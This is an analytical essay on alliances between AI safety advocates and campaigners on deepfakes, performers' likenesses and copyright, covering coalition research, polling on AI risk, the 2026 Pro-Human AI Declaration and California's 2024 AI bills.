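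A campaign under a shared name lasts longer and needs staff. Members of the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes include the Future of Life Institute, SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Equality Now. Its members want liability at every stage of the deepfake supply chain, including for AI companies. The singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance, a nonprofit for musicians, joined in August 2024, according to *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*, a press release from the institute (Cumming, 2024).

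The two newcomers gave different reasons. Lennox, who founded a charity for women and girls, wrote about sexual abuse. Jen Jacobsen, who directs the Artist Rights Alliance, worried about musicians' livelihoods and asked for rules on "nonconsensual and unlicensed" material. The Future of Life Institute probably also wanted developer liability to set a precedent for frontier safety bills.

Some of the campaign's members have since gained more than others. Victims got the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, and performers may yet get the NO FAKES Act. Neither makes developers of general image generators liable, which was the campaign demand most useful to safety advocates. Joining a campaign does not oblige a member to reject weaker bills, so SAG-AFTRA broke no promise by endorsing NO FAKES with its exemption for general tools. A safety group that wants its allies to reject weaker bills has to ask for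 that commitment before it endorses or funds a campaign.

A shared campaign suits partners who want the same clause and can describe it in a sentence. It can also give a safety group contacts in organizations that might ignore an invitation to discuss loss of control over AI.

### The pro-human principles of March 2026

Members of a standing coalition write down a common position before they know which bills they will face. The closest example in AI politics is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn. Participants drafted the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, and the institute published it on March 4 (Hardin 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*).

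More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio, Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. Among the organizations are SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

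The signers agreed on 33 principles, and the most specific ones serve safety advocates. These would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They would require an off-switch on powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before anyone built them, unless it was obvious that people could control them. These demands go well beyond the audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act.

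Several principles on liability could serve both sides. Developers would be liable for inadequate safety controls, and time limits on lawsuits would allow for harms that emerge slowly. Another principle would address both agendas by imposing criminal penalties on executives for prohibited systems aimed at children and for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

Creators got much less. The signers want clear labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work, and want people to be able to delete their personal data from training sets. A singer could argue that recordings of her voice are personal data, but a novelist would struggle to argue the same about a novel. The preamble warns that AI will replace people as "creators", yet no principle requires consent or payment for training on creative work, gives people control over digital replicas of themselves, or mentions deepfakes.

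The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published a supplementary statement on the same day. It endorsed "the spirit" of the principles and added eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining and support for copyright. Hardin's announcement lists the institute as a supporter, but a negotiator who counts on its vote should read the supplement, because the institute will ask for those eight policies.

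A copyright principle might have deterred some people from signing the declaration. One signer, Mustafa Suleyman, has led consumer AI work at Microsoft, a defendant in the consolidated copyright cases over AI training. Whatever the drafters' reason for leaving copyright out, the omission gave writers little reason to work for the rest of the declaration.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February. Eighty percent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Sixty-nine percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. Respondents chose between opposing statements, so the results depend heavily on how attractive the pollsters made the alternative, and nobody had to give up anything to agree. The poll is better evidence that the principles sound reasonable to voters than that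 they would punish a senator for ignoring them.

The declaration does not explain how signers would choose which bills to support, who would negotiate for them, or whether a member must warn the others before accepting a deal. Bannon and Rice can both believe that humanity must remain in control and still disagree about which agency should have the power to shut a system down. A standing coalition needs rules for such cases, which take time and effort. Members have to attend meetings, and if each has a veto, the coalition may be unable to respond when a sponsor offers an amendment overnight. The effort makes sense if the partners expect to campaign on several bills in the two years of the next Congress, but hardly for a single vote.

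### One organization with both agendas

An organization that pursues both agendas itself has no partner that might defect, and the same staff can decide how much of a deepfake clause to trade for a testing clause. Encode, which speaks for young people, has done this most convincingly. Anton Leicht praised it in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* for combining youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Young people have an interest in both subjects because they are frequent targets of nudify apps and would live longest with the results of advanced AI.

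Encode cannot promise the support of actors or record labels, who have their own organizations. Any group with two agendas also has to explain a concession on one to supporters who joined for the other. It needs experts in both fields, and a small group may have trouble paying for them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a more contested example. In mid-2026 Representatives Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have written the most ambitious state rules on frontier models into federal law and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

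ARI opposed the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. He attributes this to the alliance that ARI had joined in 2025 to defeat a moratorium on state AI laws. Most of ARI's partners, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never accept preemption in return for rules that covered only frontier models. ARI, a safety group, had therefore used its partners' arguments against a draft with real safety gains.

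Leicht admits that liking the draft biases him, and he concedes that ARI's strategy was a reasonable bet that a better offer would come. Events so far favor the bet, since Trahan has reportedly turned to floor preemption, which is much closer to what ARI's partners wanted. But the election may explain that change better than the advertisements do. ARI will have lost the bet if Congress passes nothing.

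### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing why

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on a rule or a result without agreement on the reasons for it. Two judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree on the sentence for a particular robbery. The usual example on a larger scale is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters agreed on a list of rights without sharing a philosophy.

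Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. They discuss researchers who work on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who work on long-term ones, such as the loss of control over advanced systems. They recommend this kind of agreement when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Their candidates for joint work include norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, and measures against disinformation and surveillance, but not copyright or performers' likenesses.

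They argue that a field has more influence when its members act together. In 2003 a public dispute between two nanotechnology researchers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left the public with a polarized caricature of the field. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for genetic engineering and helped to start an informed public debate. Scientists who opposed missile defenses agreed on concrete goals, and their work prepared the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. These are selected cases, and both successes involved experts who largely wanted the same policy, whereas safety advocates and record labels differ in both their goals and their reasons.

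This difference limits what an incompletely theorized agreement can do. Such an agreement works well for whistleblower protection, since both sides want the same clause. It works poorly for the 48-hour removal duty for intimate images, because safety advocates would back that duty only as part of a logroll, and each side would then need some assurance that the other will keep its part of the bargain.

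An amendment can expose the different reasons partners have for supporting the same clause. Suppose an alliance supports liability for makers of deepfake tools, and the sponsor offers to exempt general-purpose models. Record labels could accept, since they could still sue the makers of dedicated voice-cloning apps and whoever released a fake song. But safety advocates would lose nearly everything they had joined for. Stix and Maas acknowledge this weakness. Partners who have not examined their reasons may not know where their agreement ends until it breaks down. Negotiators can reduce the risk, without discussing extinction, by going through the likely amendments in advance and asking each partner which ones would make it leave.

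Stix and Maas also warn that partners who agree too quickly on one policy may miss a better one they would both have reached through further discussion. For example, an alliance that settled on a public list of training works might never discuss giving auditors confidential access to the data, which could give writers stronger proof of copying.

The main worry is that the agreement will be vague. If partners agree only that developers should act responsibly, they hide their disagreements and still have no policy. Parts of the pro-human declaration have this problem. It says "AI monopolies" must be avoided, but a legislator could vote for or against almost any competition bill and claim to agree. Its principle on developer liability is closer to a statute, but it does not define "inadequate safety controls", and the dispute over NO FAKES and general tools is about similar questions of definition.

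### Whether diverse coalitions win more often

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) tested whether policymakers respond more to alliances of unlike groups. She studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured how far each got the policy it wanted. More diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often on issues that were prominent among lobbyists, but less often on issues that were not.

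Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about making a decision without broad support when many groups are watching. Members of a mixed coalition also have more reason to overcome their differences when they face many competitors. When few groups are involved, they still have the difficulty of working with unlike partners but get little credit for it.

In his dissertation, *Prioritized Interests*, which he later developed into an article for the *Journal of Politics*, Lorenz (2017) examined 4,757 US House and Senate bills from 2005 to 2014 to find out which ones a committee would mark up (debate and amend) or report to the full chamber. To measure the diversity of each bill's support, he counted how many of 430 industries and causes had groups supporting it and subtracted the number with groups opposing it. Three drug companies count as one interest, but an insurer, a doctors'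 association and a patients' group count as three. By this measure, a second AI safety group would probably add nothing to a bill's support, while an actors' union would add a point.

Committees were more likely to take up bills with diverse support. Large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions made no measurable difference. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz gives two Republican bills from 2017 as examples. The tax cut had fewer organizations behind it than against it, but its supporters were more diverse, and it passed. The bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents were more diverse than its supporters. He also found that diversity mattered more when different parties controlled the White House and at least one chamber of Congress, as they will from January 2027.

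Lorenz discusses two weaknesses in his design. He used bills that the research group Maplight had judged newsworthy, and committees reported about 21 percent of them, compared with 7 percent of all bills. He argues that this selection would, if anything, make his estimates too low. Groups may also join a bill because it is already moving. He controlled for the number of groups lobbying and thought it unlikely that latecomers would consistently come from new industries and side with supporters. His reasoning is plausible, but an inoffensive bill could attract both diverse support and a committee's attention without one causing the other.

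*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) examines the lobbying that preceded the American welfare reform of 1996. Advocates for poor people had little money, so they worked with unlike partners, whom they chose issue by issue. The partners pooled different resources and brought policymakers different information. A single case study can show how such an alliance works but not how often such alliances succeed. The advocates' influence was clearly limited, since Congress passed a law much stricter on poor families than they wanted.

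According to Lorenz, Phinney also found that diverse coalitions tend to form when an issue is prominent, its effects are uncertain and the two sides are closely matched. Major AI bills in 2026 have at least the first two features. Similarly, *Lobbying Makes Strange Bedfellows* (2018), based on 143 interviews about 72 European Commission policies, found that mixed coalitions of business and other groups usually formed on issues with a lot of media coverage. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of diversity from the effect of public attention, which may be why Junk's distinction between prominent and quiet issues matters so much.

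Similar research on federal agencies is relevant to the FTC's possible update of its impersonation rule. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analyzed comments that groups had signed together on nearly 350 proposed rules. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions with many types of organization, but not from coalitions that were merely bipartisan. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* found that groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor gained influence when their coalitions were diverse and had financial capacity, but not from working in a coalition by itself. Money therefore seems to matter in rulemaking, although Lorenz detected no effect of campaign contributions in committees and the two studies measured different kinds of money.

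The main problem with applying this research to an alliance on AI is that a coalition can succeed even if one of its members gains nothing. Lorenz recorded which groups supported a bill and whether a committee took it up, but not what each group gained. NO FAKES would score well on his measure because it has a mix of supporters, and it did get through committee, but it contains nothing for safety advocates.

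The researchers also did not distinguish between groups that want a clause and groups that endorse it as a favor. Senators might take SAG-AFTRA's support for incident reporting less seriously if they thought the union gave it in exchange for help with NO FAKES. The figures also come from earlier disputes, mostly over more familiar risks. Few lobbyists then were asking Congress to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet happened, so nobody knows whether diverse support would help as much with such a request.

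### A narrow alliance or a broad one

Leicht argues against a broad alliance from the safety side. In a 2025 essay, he warns that a mass movement would get stuck on outdated demands, because the most useful safety policies change as the technology does. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design and use the number of deaths to show progress, but no such number exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Without a measure of success, a movement could drift toward its members' other concerns, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Opponents could then blame every safety organization for the movement's worst moments.

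He also fears that money from safety donors would discredit genuine public concern. Officials already watch which groups those donors fund, he writes, and could dismiss all public support as artificial. He would prefer separate organizations that each represent a real constituency on its own subject, such as artists on copyright.

But his advice creates a similar risk. He sees it as an advantage that such groups would not look like safety organizations. If safety donors paid for an artists' group and a reporter traced the money, officials would have the evidence he warns about. Artists might also feel used. Donors can reduce these risks by disclosing their support and letting the artists choose their own positions, including ones that safety advocates dislike.

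In *The Flood*, Leicht goes further and calls for several safety organizations with different allies. He describes a politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the usual partners on copyright or privacy, and who learns from the campaign against Trahan that compromise leads to attack ads. According to Leicht, supporters of one united effort answer that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and cannot build a majority against unions and child-safety groups, so safety advocates have to work with those groups. That argument has become stronger since Democrats won both chambers in November. But most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, which supports Leicht's case for safety groups that conservatives trust.

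Some campaigners on present harms do not want a broad alliance either. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, urges them to resist "AI safety" as a political banner. He fears that it will produce a bureaucracy of audits and evaluations that leaves companies' collection of other people's data unchallenged. Writers have good reason to share that fear, because a model could pass every safety test after its developer had trained it on their books without permission. To answer Chen, a safety group would have to put a clause on data collection in its own bill, since inviting campaigners to join a safety coalition would confirm his point.

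Others want safety advocates to broaden their base quickly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a violent attack by someone influenced by writing on AI catastrophe may have been foreseeable, because experts alarmed people before building an appealing coalition through which they could act politically. One attack is weak evidence for a theory about a whole movement. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more practical proposal. It recommends meeting people in unions, churches and town halls, and building a coalition against concentrated power even though the members' reasons would not fully overlap.

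Leicht's objections apply mainly to a mass movement united by a mood. They have less force against an alliance of existing organizations that agree on particular clauses, keep their own members and can leave. Junk's results suggest that the best size of an alliance depends on the clause. Fights over audits or preemption will attract many lobbyists, so a safety group should want unions, performers and child-safety campaigners on its side. Far fewer people will argue about an auditor's qualifications or how quickly a developer must report a failed shutdown. A few specialists will probably do better alone on those clauses, since partners with no stake in the details would mostly slow them down.

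## Answering the charge that one cause crowds out the other

Safety advocates and campaigners on present harms have long accused each other of taking attention that their own cause needs. Partners in an alliance who still believe this will hold back staff, money and endorsements.

### The two accusations

Critics of safety advocates say that talk of human extinction distracts people from AI's present victims. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm, and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates extreme risks. (Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.) *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports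 that the House of Lords also called such fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

The charge holds only if talk of extinction has some effect, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives, and that effect then draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts most of these links. Investment may have caused the worry about extinction rather than the reverse, since ChatGPT probably brought in the investors, whose money then made people worry. Companies also talk a good deal about immediate harms, since these harms damage their brands. But the paper accepts that executives who fight regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract governments.

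Campaigners on deepfakes face the reverse accusation, that their bills let politicians claim to have dealt with AI. A senator who voted for the TAKE IT DOWN Act can make that claim to voters, although the act puts no duties on developers of frontier models. Safety advocates fear that such votes use up the political will for stronger laws.

Voters, at least, do not seem satisfied. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, about ten months after President Trump signed the act. Sixty-five percent of respondents, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent said it had done too much. However, the survey has no earlier figure to compare with, and platforms did not yet have to remove images within 48 hours at the time. It also cannot show whether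 legislators felt they had done enough.

### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first accusation in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

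One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how significant its impact would be.

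The table shows how much the headlines about humanity's survival changed these ratings. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. A dash means the study did not use that scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
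| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Warnings of catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, in the first study, also more worried about present harms. The only figure that supports the charge is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one per category. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

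The experiments have several limits. The researchers recruited participants from Prolific, a paid online panel, and balanced them by gender and ideology, but the sample was not representative. Participants read five headlines once, which is a weak imitation of years of news coverage. The experiments ran two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and a real incident may compete for attention more strongly than a forecast does. The article gives no effect size for the opposite question, whether reading about deepfakes makes people less worried about catastrophe.

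The main limit of these experiments for a negotiator is that respondents can give high scores to both kinds of harm, while a Senate leader has to divide limited time between bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that one concern distracts individuals from the other, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who think that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

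Events in Congress do not settle whether one cause crowds out the other. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law two years after warnings of extinction from AI first made headlines, so those warnings did not block it. The NO FAKES Act sat on the Senate calendar through the second half of 2026 while members wrote bills in response to the Hugging Face attack. Earlier versions of the bill had also stalled, so the delay may not be due to crowding out, though a record label might see it that way.

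*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that one concern sometimes distracts from another but says one should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. That is a reasonable assumption about public opinion. When the dispute is over committee hours or lobbyists' time, however, safety advocates would do better to offer a partner some of their own than to cite a survey.

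### What polls say about both kinds of harm

Many people hold both worries, though not equally strongly. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. In the *Technology and Its Effects poll results*, 14 percent were very concerned about human extinction and 63 percent were very concerned about misinformation. The questions covered all technology, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or social media.

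Polls about AI alone found more fear in autumn 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity. People can more easily say that this could happen than be concerned that it will, which may explain part of the difference from YouGov's 41 percent.

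Campaigners on deepfakes and voice clones can cite *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which asked Americans about eight possible effects of AI. Fake photos and audio that could manipulate an election came first, with almost 40 percent "extremely concerned". AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information came second, with just over half very or extremely concerned. In open-ended answers to Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, people mentioned job losses most, followed by misinformation, including deepfakes.

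Poll results that every side can cite are less useful in a negotiation. In October, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A novelist worried about copyright and a researcher worried about loss of control could both have given that answer.

Question wording can also change poll results substantially. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026)). It also asked whether to ban a local data center, and 57 percent chose the ban when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. Allies should therefore check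 what choice a poll gave respondents before quoting it to a senator, because an opponent's pollster can easily get a different answer by offering a different choice.

### Which messages move people

Several groups have tested which descriptions of AI risk make people want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. Those about weapons of mass destruction fell in between and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

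The paper suggests some reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage most with things they can relate to their own lives. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so a message in last place could still persuade some people. It also measured what respondents found compelling, not whether they supported a particular regulation. None of the six themes was deepfakes, voice fraud or copyright, so the results do not show that a voice-clone campaign would attract more support than one about catastrophe.

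Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, found a similar pattern in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. The trial measured people's willingness to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index that set environmental harms at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. These second-hand figures are relative scores, not percentages of people.

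The Hugging Face attack may have changed how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants turned a dial to rate a script as they listened. In July, the script argued that people should worry because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and both groups found catastrophe plausible. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

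Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A finding from the first round may be more useful to an alliance. Participants supported the six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that holds more widely, a union leader can ask her members to support incident reporting without first persuading them that AI might kill everyone.

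### Being open about motives

Given these results, safety groups are tempted to campaign on present harms to build support for frontier rules. Engagious planned to start with people's current concerns and then "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks. Its script opened with jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. But among the six policies at the end, only a stronger say for citizens over data centers clearly addresses one of those concerns, and none of the six has a clause written for children.

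Mixed motives are common in politics and need not be dishonest. Suppose a safety group supports a voice-clone bill because it would help fraud victims, and also because its rule on developers' responsibility could later extend to cyberattacks. The group can give both reasons to a performers' union at their first meeting. The union may then ask for more in return, knowing that the group gains from the bill, and opponents may quote the admission to suggest that the group does not care about performers. But the union also learns early which amendments would make the group withdraw its support, such as an exemption for general-purpose models.

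Hiding the motive avoids those problems until someone discovers it, perhaps in a grant application or from a former employee. The union's leaders would then have to explain to their members why they had trusted the group, and safety groups that had been open from the start would lose trust too.

Some of the research has a publicly stated purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues write that mobilizing people around everyday concerns can create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risk. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, says the results are for AI safety campaigners and their funders, and lists the lab's recent donors. But a document written for donors does not inform campaign partners, let alone parents who sign a petition, so the group that uses the research has to tell them its purpose directly.

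Critics have long accused safety advocates of serving the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi describe the complaint that stories of extinction suit the industry because they turn attention to speculative future systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that OpenAI tried to restrict discussion of all harms, which does not fit a plan to promote one kind to hide the rest. That reply addresses one company's strategy but does not show who funds a particular safety group, so a group that faces this accusation should also disclose its donors.

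In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other organizations urged OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot initiative, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and accused the company of using child safety to hide its own interest. EPIC (2026) said the measure was "designed to protect OpenAI, not children", because its protections were too narrow and it limited families' ability to sue.

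Much of EPIC's case rests on what the initiative would do, so readers can check it without knowing what OpenAI's executives intended. Performers can judge a safety group's proposals the same way. If the voice-clone clause is one their own lawyers would have written, the group's other motive does the bill little harm. The danger comes later, when the group has to choose between improving that clause and saving its own safety clause.

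### Two tests for partners

The first test is whether each partner can state the other's aim in words the other would accept, and both sides could do better. In a 2025 essay in Waging Nonviolence, a researcher at Social Change Lab praises campaigns against particular AI harms, such as the one that led cities to ban facial recognition, but calls them "disparate and localized" because they do not address larger systemic risks. Someone arrested after a false match might see stopping such arrests as the campaign's whole purpose. On the other side, Emma Hoes announced her study by contrasting present harms with "sci-fi doom", a phrase few safety advocates would accept as a description of their concern.

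It would be fairer to say that safety advocates want developers to show they can control a powerful system before releasing it, and that members of a performers' union want to decide who may copy their voices and on what terms. At a first meeting, each partner can describe the other's aim in a sentence and have the other correct it. If after an hour the union still describes the safety group's aim as "stopping killer robots", the two are not ready to sign a joint letter.

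The second test is whether either partner spends money or lobbying time on the other's bill. Shared statements are weak evidence. ARI's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI commission to oppose preemption* announced a joint campaign with the progressive group Demand Progress and mentioned safeguards for children, protections for workers and limits on data centers. But the petition itself was against preemption, which ARI was already fighting for its own reasons. A safety group's comments on the FTC's impersonation rule, or a union's meeting with a senator about incident reports, would be better evidence.

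Partners can check some of this in public records. Registered lobbyists in Washington file quarterly reports that list the bills they worked on. The reports give total spending but not spending on each bill, so a partner should also ask who attended which meetings. If a safety group has raised voice clones only in meetings about its own frontier bill, the union has good reason to ask what the group will do once that bill passes.

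## Choosing between one package and separate bills

Partners who lobby for each other's demands have to decide whether to put them in one bill. Legislators accept or reject a package as a whole, but if the demands are in separate bills, the more popular one can become law while the other fails.

Legislatures have generally found it easier to protect people from deepfakes than to put duties on frontier developers. A safety group therefore usually has more to gain from combining the two in one package than a performers' union does, since the union would risk a bill that might well pass alone.

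### How a package gains and loses votes

Suppose a chamber of 100 members is considering a deepfake clause and an audit clause. Thirty-five members like both, 20 like only the deepfake clause, 10 like only the audit clause and 35 like neither. In separate votes, the deepfake clause passes by 55 to 45 and the audit clause fails by 45 to 55.

If the sponsors combine the clauses, the package needs votes from at least 16 of the 30 members who like only one of them. If all 30 care more about the clause they like than the one they dislike, the package passes with 65 votes. If only half of them do, it gets 50 votes and fails, and the deepfake campaigners lose a clause that had a majority.

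Under the US Senate's higher threshold of 60 votes, neither clause would pass alone, but a package that won over 25 of the 30 would pass both. Deepfake campaigners should then want a package as much as the safety group does. The partners therefore need to know how many votes each clause has before they argue about the form of the bill.

A package also combines the opponents of its clauses. An audit clause draws opposition from AI developers, and a takedown clause draws it from platforms and civil-liberties groups. By Lorenz's measure of a bill's support, a package gains only if each added clause attracts more new supporters than new opponents. Combining two clauses therefore adds less opposition when the same companies oppose both than when each has different opponents.

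A dispute over one part of a package can also delay the rest. The European Union's AI Act combined rules on subjects ranging from hiring software to deepfake labels. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, and that dispute endangered the whole law until negotiators reached a compromise in December. The Act passed the next year, but supporters of its other rules had to wait for the dispute to be settled.

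Lawmakers can link demands without putting them in one bill. California's constitution limits each statute to one subject. Courts read the limit loosely, but sponsors there usually use separate bills. They can write into each bill that it takes effect only if the other becomes law, so a governor who wants one must sign both. Legislative leaders can also promise to bring two bills to a vote on the same day, although that promise does not bind the governor.

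The table compares seven outcomes in four jurisdictions.

| Case | What was joined | Result for campaigners on mundane harms | Result for safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Nothing: separate bills in one session | Laws on digital replicas, sexual deepfakes and disclosure of training data | Governor vetoed SB 1047 |
| California, 2025 | Nothing: separate bills | Law on faster court orders against replicas | SB 53 became law |
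| California, 2026 | Nothing: separate bills | Laws on replicas and synthetic performers, but a copyright bill died | Laws on independent auditors |
| New York, 2025 | Nothing: separate bills | Laws on synthetic performers and dead people's likenesses | RAISE Act became law in a weaker form |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | Copyright amendment attached to a data bill, and a plan for one wide AI bill | New crime for intimate deepfakes, but only reports on copyright | No frontier bill |
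| EU code of practice, 2025 | One code with chapters that companies could sign separately | Copyright chapter that xAI did not sign | Safety chapter that xAI signed |
| EU omnibus, 2026 | Ban on AI-made intimate images joined to a delay of other duties | The ban, but later protection against harmful uses such as biased hiring software | Little direct effect |

### California in 2024

SAG-AFTRA won two of its priorities in California on September 17, 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 beside the union's president, Fran Drescher. Under AB 2602, a contract clause that lets a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's work is unenforceable if, for example, it does not reasonably describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. AB 1836 bars replicas of dead performers in films and recordings without prior consent, which SAG-AFTRA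 says must come from the estate. The bills had little opposition in the legislature. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) reported that the state Senate approved AB 2602 by 37 votes to 1.

Newsom also signed several laws against sexual deepfakes and AB 2013, which requires AI developers to post information about their training data on their websites. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) gives a total of 17 AI laws signed in 30 days but lists 18.

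SB 1047, the frontier safety bill, was still awaiting Newsom's signature. It would have required developers of the largest models to share safety plans with the state's attorney general and to be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. On September 24 more than 125 people from the entertainment industry asked Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). Drescher and the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, were among them. The signers thanked Newsom for the performers' laws and argued that SB 1047 would protect everyone. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

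Performers gave safety advocates real support by asking Newsom, who had just helped them, to sign SB 1047 despite his reluctance. But they asked a week after he had signed their own bills, when they had nothing left to withhold. If sponsors had made AB 2602 and SB 1047 depend on each other, Newsom could not have rejected the safety bill without also rejecting the performers.

Governor Gavin Newsom might still have vetoed a package that combined SB 1047 with the performers' bill. SB 1047 divided his own party, and Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, all California Democrats in Congress, had urged a veto. Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Performers would have had to risk a bill that had passed the Senate with one dissenting vote, and few union leaders could have defended that risk to their members.

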